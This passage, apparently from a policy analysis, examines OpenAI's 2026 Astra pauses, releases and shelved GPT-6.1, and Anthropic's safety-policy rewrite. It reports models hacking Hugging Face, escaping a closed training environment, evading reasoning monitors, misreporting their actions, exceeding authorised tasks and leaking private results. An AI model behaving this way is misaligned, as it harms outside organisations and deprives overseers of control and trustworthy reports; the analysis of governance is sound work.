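OpenAI's Astra models are the best-documented test so far of whether a written safety framework affects releases. In August 2026, the company announced that Astra might have reached Critical, its highest danger level, which it had defined more than a year earlier. Over about the next three months, it reported two pauses in training, released one Astra model, shelved a second and released a third. It explained most of these decisions at the time, so outsiders can compare its reasons with the dates.

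### The warning of 7 August

During an internal test in July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day.

The Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections, and to having safeguards in place during development. The safeguards had to cover misuse by outsiders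 and staff, and harm the model might cause by itself.

OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model worked as an agent.

It is debatable whether this partial pause satisfied the framework. The framework requires a halt when a model has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. If OpenAI only expects a model to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards but doesn't clearly require a halt. OpenAI could therefore continue some of the work without breaking the rule, though a stricter company might have stopped all of it until it knew whether the model was Critical.

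Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. On this account, the government did not ask for the delay, although it had asked for one with GPT-5.6 in June.

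### The August pause and its cost

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened the security of its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. A significant number of Astra jobs also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

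OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The proportion varies a lot between tasks, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI's whole computing bill rose by a fifth. The company said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

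*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That range doesn't include the cost of pausing training, for which OpenAI has not published an estimate.

Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, but that the pause would affect releases further off, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

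### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Astra also got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because its training data might have included some of these flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

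The definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have used that gap to argue that Astra fell short of Critical. It chose the stricter rating, which is some evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

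These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what scores Astra needed. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose a required level for each safeguard, so they may have set one internally. Without knowing that level, an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably above it or whether staff saw the result and then decided it was good enough. Filters and monitoring would also catch some of the requests that Astra failed to refuse.

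OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stricter limits, which OpenAI expected to hinder some legitimate work.

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of its main protections, monitors that rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to hide, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI released the model without fixing the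 weakness, relying more on Astra to behave well than on its own ability to detect misbehaviour.

### A second halt and a shelved model

On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

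This pause was broader than the August one, but shorter. It lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which summarised OpenAI's later account. OpenAI said its safety case for the training had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. This explanation did not depend on a Critical rating.

On 28 September, the day before leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier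 models. A model that keeps going despite obstacles is more useful, but it may also do things nobody authorised.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) repeats further details from The Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it had not accurately disclosed its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. OpenAI had expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so withholding it affected the company's main products.

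OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

### The delays in weeks

| Delay | Length | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| First training pause, summer 2026 | Two weeks | OpenAI gave no start or end date |
| Largest planned training run, on hold until 28 August | At least ten days; more than three weeks if the hold began with the first pause | OpenAI gave only the restart date |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | Unknown; just under four weeks passed between the warning and the release | OpenAI had announced no earlier launch date |
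| Second training pause, September | 11 days | Whether it moved any release date |
| Astra release planned for October | About two to seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 came out | The planned day in October, and whether GPT-6.2 would have come out in November anyway |

These periods can't be added together, because some overlap and a pause in training doesn't always postpone a launch by the same amount. The shelved October release is the clearest measure of a delay that customers would notice, because it had a planned month to compare with.

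### Whether the Critical rating caused the August pause

The rating probably did not cause the first pause, which appears to have started before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On 18 August, the company described the two-week pause as over, which would mean it started by 4 August. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems.

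Other evidence points to the break-in. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. At a security conference in the week of the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began, according to the Russian news site The Insider, which cites the Guardian.

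OpenAI's own explanation was less clear. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Both statements could be true if staff had already planned some of the safeguards and the break-in made them a priority. Forlini also points out that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But a reader who saw only the 18 August announcement, which mentioned both the incident and the rating, could easily have given the framework too much credit for the pause.

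The framework probably had more influence on what happened after 7 August. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests that involved tools. Once it decided that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, and it dates the change to that decision. For the same reason, it applied its strictest security rules to Astra and kept many jobs on hold until they complied. This is good evidence that the framework affected work on Astra, though the July break-in might have led OpenAI to take similar precautions with any model that was much better at hacking.

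Anthropic is a rough comparison for OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting and paused. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, but in February it had dropped its general commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in mid-August that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary.

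That is the pattern one would expect if the rule mattered. But the incidents differed. Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment. OpenAI's first pause also seems to have come before the rating, so the halting rule may have had little influence on that pause.

In July, OpenAI had also pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns without a Critical rating. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the company disclosed this the day before it reported the Hugging Face break-in. Among other things, the model had published test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

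### The standard that GPT-6.1 failed

No published threshold seems to have required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. A model can go beyond its instructions or misreport its work without reaching a danger level in any of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories.

Deception does appear elsewhere in the framework. "Undermining safeguards" is one of the research categories, which have no threshold. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, its safeguards must work even if the model tends to undermine them. An appendix suggests how OpenAI might argue that a powerful model is safe. For example, OpenAI could show that the model reliably follows instructions, and the appendix lists lying to a user as an example of evidence against that.

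OpenAI could therefore have used the framework to justify its decision. If GPT-6.1 was about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, its tendency to exceed its authority would have weakened the case that its safeguards were sufficient. But Jain's published remarks referred to a "bar" for safety and alignment, not to the framework. The appendix is also illustrative and contains no pass mark.

OpenAI's other published rules don't set a threshold either. The levels for loss of control in its legal framework mainly concern a model escaping human oversight. The guidelines it published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 cover training, not release. The closest match is a promise from May 2025. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 fits that promise well, but OpenAI had not said how much deception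 would block a launch.

The standard was therefore internal. If staff wrote it down before they tested GPT-6.1, it was a safety policy that delayed a release. If leaders judged the results unacceptable only after seeing them, the decision resembled Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which also depended on executives' judgement. Outsiders can't tell which happened or check whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard.

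In November, OpenAI gave more detail about the safety reviews that a model must pass, first before staff can use it and again before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave well. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find gaps. Once staff start using a model for everyday work, how well it behaves matters more, because it has access to more systems. IT Home adds that OpenAI can now stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

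This gives outsiders a better idea of when OpenAI makes its decisions, but not of what a model must score. OpenAI also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group assesses every release the framework covers. The word "may" could reflect the larger number of decisions, since the new procedure includes steps long before a release. It could also let staff skip the group's review where the framework would require it. OpenAI didn't mention the group's recommendation in its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, so the posts don't show whether it influenced the result.

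### An outdated framework and a divided team

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that went "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

This description of the problem is fair. The framework had thresholds for hacking but none for the behaviour that later stopped GPT-6.1, and it had few specific rules for training, where the September failure happened. OpenAI added protections before it had finished the new text, so it didn't leave its models under rules it considered inadequate.

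But OpenAI did not update the framework before Astra became Critical, although it had expected to. It therefore had to decide what a Critical standard should include when it already had a model that needed to meet one. The people who set the standard could know which protections Astra had and which would take months to build. They may have set a demanding standard anyway, but one set in 2025 would have been more convincing.

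The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as disbanding a team. According to Constantin, neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate risk areas.

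The new arrangement didn't stop OpenAI from finding, about a week after the reported break-up, that Astra might be Critical. It probably didn't violate the framework either, because Version 2 gives most of the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders and doesn't require a separate team for the tests. The disadvantage is that there may no longer be a single team looking at all of a model's abilities, which can combine across subjects. Jain could do this as head of safety, but would have many other responsibilities.

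OpenAI had also recently lost several experienced safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a reason to slow down that was largely unrelated to its written rules, though employees may care more about a pause the company has promised in writing.

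### Genuine caution or good publicity

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible model for handling safety concerns. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, without setting the length of a delay in advance. Freedman also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort.

There is a good case that OpenAI's rules did hold back its Astra models. Forlini describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company also gave its model the worst possible rating, disclosed weaknesses in its monitoring, and abandoned a model after the September incident. It did so even though commercial pressure gave it good reason to avoid unnecessary delays. Yicai reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew to $12.3 billion in the second quarter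 of 2026, and that investors were disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's.

Sceptics have pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI can check why a training run stopped. Some commenters quoted by Yicai suspected that the pause was marketing. Others worried that AI companies would start to use "safety" to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and after the Hugging Face break-in it needed to show investors and politicians that it was in control. A pause could help it do so, even if it had other reasons for pausing.

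A shortage of computing power is another possible motive for pausing training, since a pause could free chips for paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At the same time, Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with rival companies. The shortage came after Astra's release, so it can't explain the August pause. It is a more plausible explanation for the September pause, although OpenAI had also just discovered a specific security failure that gave it good reason to stop.

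The more serious doubt is whether the standards were high enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because it believed the new protections were in place. Just over three weeks later, a model got past them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, described the earlier security upgrades as insufficient. OpenAI had been willing to wait, but it decided for itself when it had waited long enough, and it was wrong. In September it again promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), which left the decision to OpenAI, as in August.

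## Why do companies rewrite their safety policies?

OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it needed stricter rules than its framework contained. Anthropic had rewritten its policy six months earlier, and the best-known change loosened it by dropping the company's promise to pause. Companies usually say they rewrote a policy because of what they learned from experience. That is often true, but a company also has a motive to change a rule that is about to work against its interests, and it can give the same explanation in either case.

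### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that would keep the risk acceptable. But version 2, from October 2024, had greatly broadened the original exception for extreme emergencies. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The clause was in a footnote, and they say Anthropic failed to correct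 the many people who thought the promise to pause was binding.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise with three narrower ones that depend on what rivals do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. As Anthropic now words them:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
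- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but for future models it now starts from weaker protections and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. Previously, it started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the danger that rivals' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

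### Anthropic's reasons for the change

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which companies each act sensibly on their own but the result is bad for everyone. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

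The second reason is that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a high threshold, it could be forced to adopt very expensive protections or stop work. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has described the pressure not to make such a finding as enormous. The tests were also ambiguous enough that wishful thinking could influence the conclusions.

Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which said that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became dangerous enough to need these levels, but federal politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic said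 it decided against defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The point about honesty is a convincing criticism of the old design, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause. The company could instead have let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The point about security is stronger, because promising to pause until an impossible condition is met means promising to stop indefinitely. But even an indefinite stop would be worth it if it made the world safer, so Anthropic's case depends mainly on whether pausing alone would make the world safer.

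### When a lone pause backfires

Suppose two companies, Careful and Hasty, are both close to building a model that could cause a catastrophe. Careful is one month ahead, and either company can pause for three months to finish its safeguards. The risk of a catastrophe depends on which company builds the model first and whether it paused. The risk is 6% if Careful is first without pausing, 2% if Careful pauses and is still first, and 10% if Hasty is first without pausing. Each company also has a score out of 10 that combines its profits with its interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The numbers are invented.

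| | Hasty continues | Hasty pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful continues** | Careful 5, Hasty 3; risk 6% | Careful 7, Hasty 1; risk 6% |
| **Careful pauses** | Careful 1, Hasty 6; risk 10% | Careful 6, Hasty 4; risk 2% |

Hasty does better by continuing whatever Careful does. It scores 3 instead of 1 if Careful continues, and 6 instead of 4 if Careful pauses. Careful also does better by continuing, scoring 5 instead of 1 if Hasty continues, and 7 instead of 6 if Hasty pauses. Both therefore continue, and Careful scores 5 and Hasty 3, although they would score 6 and 4 if both paused. If Careful pauses alone, Hasty overtakes it and the risk rises from 6% to 10%, so Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is right in this case.

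If Careful instead starts five months ahead, it can pause for three months and still finish first, so the risk falls to 2% even if Hasty never stops. With a one-month lead, Careful could still pause for two or three weeks to do the most urgent work.

The risk of pausing also depends on whether Hasty would follow. If the chance that it would is 50%, the expected risk of pausing with a one-month lead is half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%, the same as if Careful had continued. If the chance is 75%, the expected risk falls to 4%. Going by its scores, Hasty has no reason to follow an unconditional pause, but Careful could offer to pause only if Hasty does. Hasty would then score 4 points if both pause and 3 if neither does, so it should accept. For this to work, each company must be able to check that the other has stopped, since each could still gain by cheating. Anthropic's commitment to match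 careful competitors follows similar logic, but it applies only if all of them qualify, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

The example also assumes that Hasty is much more dangerous than Careful. If Hasty's model carried a risk of 7% instead of 10%, Careful's pause would reduce the expected risk as long as Hasty had more than a 20% chance of pausing too. If the two companies were equally safe, a lone pause could not increase the expected risk. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is substantially safer than whoever would overtake it, and every developer is inclined to believe this about itself.

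Real companies also influence each other in ways the table leaves out. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments to act. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes others race by racing itself. If so, Hasty's speed partly depends on Careful's.

Losing the lead may also matter less than Anthropic's argument implies. Chief executive Dario Amodei says the company leads by example in a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for the others.

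The best evidence on the size of leads also comes from Amodei, who says the gap between American developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese companies is usually no longer than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a leading developer can pause for several weeks and keep its lead, but would probably lose it by pausing for a year. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos-class models until June 2026.

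### Objections to the rewrite

Many critics accept that one company pausing alone could be pointless, but still object that Anthropic broke its word. In the first of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements between AI companies or with governments harder to trust. He also thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of waiting until a dangerous model was ready. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held to account. These views are compatible, because if a company faces no consequences for breaking a promise it should not have made, people have little reason to believe the next one.

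The escape clause is a partial defence because it allowed Anthropic to relax its rules only if another developer reached a threshold first, or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first.

Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy Anthropic's retreat without its new reports, since many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. There is some evidence against this. OpenAI kept its rule on halting development and did pause in August 2026, though probably not mainly because of that rule. OpenAI had also added a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so a weakening elsewhere isn't necessarily imitation.

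Anthropic also now sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out of its published reports. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It planned to publish a report comparing the two by 1 January 2027. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This is better than a vague claim of progress because Anthropic had chosen a fairly specific measure beforehand, but it ran both sides of the comparison and judged the result itself. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not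 whether its decisions were good.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought it was giving up less than it seemed. As they saw it, the alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred an open change with more reporting. They still think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

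In his second post, Mowshowitz is less impressed by the reports, because there is no longer a check that must be passed before release. Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself, and he thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is good if enough is at stake. He also worries that Anthropic has stopped preparing to be able to pause at all.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger on release decisions. The public can learn from a candid report that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to act on it, and the new policy allows Anthropic to publish the report and release the model anyway. The new reports are more valuable for models that only staff use, since outsiders would otherwise know very little about them.

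### Smaller changes since 2025

Most changes to safety policies attract far less attention. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define each new safety level, and the tests for it, before building models that needed the level below, so it would have had to define level 4 before it had a level 3 model. The company dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This explanation is reasonable, but the original promise was useful because it made Anthropic decide what the next level required before it had a model that would be expensive to protect.

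On 14 May, eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic also stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the model added little to that risk. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the stricter rule, and it does not mention any discovery in the weeks before the launch that would explain the change.

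OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a riskier system, but first it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's exception at the time, which could apply before a rival had released anything. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and its competitors' weakest safeguards could still influence its own.

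Google changed a different kind of promise in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The collective action argument is weaker here than for a pause, because a company that refuses weapons work loses contracts but doesn't obviously help a less careful developer build the most advanced model first.

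Anthropic has also revised its thresholds several times since the rewrite. It changed the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated AI research in July, shortly before its August risk report. A model now crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic added that AI assistance that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without it. This exclusion makes the threshold harder to cross in some cases, but it fits the threshold's purpose of detecting AI progress that is speeding itself up.

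### The events of November 2026

Four months later, Anthropic apparently concluded that it had crossed this threshold. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times said just before Anthropic's shares began trading that the company had activated part of its policy. Techkoll also relays a claim that by 10 November, the wording on dramatically accelerated AI development in Anthropic's filing for the share sale had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met". Techkoll's article is AI-written, relies on the newspaper's headline and introduction, and doesn't specify which part of the policy Anthropic activated. But the claim fits the findings of METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified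 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

If the report is right, it supports Anthropic's argument about honesty. The company had said that burdensome requirements discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed the threshold that triggered them, and it made this admission after easing the requirements. It also had a legal reason to be frank, because a company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors. The first two promises about rivals apply once a model crosses the threshold, so Anthropic would have to delay if it had a clear lead and did not yet have a strong argument that it had contained the risk.

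On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

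Anthropic announced the February rewrite with a long explanation, so the word "quietly" doesn't fit it. The word better fits how Anthropic dropped the level 4 promise. The policy's changelog records the change, but the summary of that version on Anthropic's web page mentions only the commitment that replaced the promise. Some of the people behind the statement have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. These ties are a reason to check the accusations, but Anthropic's own documents record most of the changes to the pledges.

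Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and it appears not to have published a direct reply since. Before the share sale, Amodei had defended both the rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility in his reply to Nathan Calvin. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei had told Calvin that the company argued for a stronger California law than the one that passed.

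On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), while dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work.

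Anthropic made this decision without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is consistent with its February argument, because six weeks is short compared with a lead of a few months, but it shows that the argument can't justify refusing every lone pause. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. This is only a weak sign that others might follow, since a company gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% that day, so investors don't seem to have punished the company, though other news may have affected the price.

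The six-week delay, like the restriction of Mythos, seems to have depended on what Anthropic's leaders thought was right at the time. The policy probably did not force it, since Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, though whichever part of the policy Anthropic activated may have contributed. The November statement can't be the only explanation, because Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

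### How to tell learning from retreat

Outsiders can check when a company changed a rule, whether the change made the rule stricter or looser, and how openly the company announced it, but they can't see the company's motives.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes its weapons pledge, February 2025 | No known product depended on it | Looser | Announced, with competition as one reason |
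| Anthropic drops the level 4 promise, March 2025 | Seven weeks before its first model with level 3 protections | Looser | In the changelog, but missing from the web summary |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | Before it had rated any model High | Looser, with conditions | Announced, with the conditions |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before the launch it affected | Looser | Published and described as minor |
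| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | On the day staff began using an early version of Mythos | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Announced, with a long explanation |
| Anthropic revises its AI research threshold, July 2026 | Four months before it reportedly crossed the threshold | Looser in some cases | In the changelog, with a reason |

Timing is the most useful check on a company's motives, because a company that changes a rule just before a launch usually knows which version its model can meet. The exclusion of insiders looks worst on this test. The February rewrite is harder to judge. Mythos did not cross any threshold that would have required a pause, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed the rewrite to release it, but the company knew it was approaching levels it might be unable to meet.

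A single loosened rule is weak evidence of why a company changed its policy, since some rules really are too strict. A pattern over several years is more informative. A company that is learning from experience should sometimes find that a rule was too weak, as Anthropic did in October 2024 when it added a threshold for automated AI research. At the same time, it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not by itself call for level 3 protections. If nearly all of a company's changes make the next launch easier, experience probably isn't the main reason for them.

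Zhu's study found that developers announce weaker commitments less often than stronger ones, so comparing the full texts is a more reliable way to find these changes than reading a company's own summary. It also helps to check when the company's stated reason first applied. A new test result or a failed safeguard can explain why a rule changed this month, but an argument that was equally available a year ago can't explain the timing.

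Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change on the day the change takes effect, so outsiders have no time to object beforehand. A company that wanted to show it was learning could announce any weaker rule 60 days in advance and keep the old rule for models it was already testing. Had Anthropic done this, it could not have launched Opus 4 without the original insider protections.

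## What does research on codes and safety rules in other fields show?

Researchers can compare what people do with and without an ethics code or a surgical checklist, which is rarely possible for an AI release. Some gave a code to randomly chosen people and not to others, and some counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. Their results range from no visible effect to a near-halving of deaths.

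### An experiment with software developers

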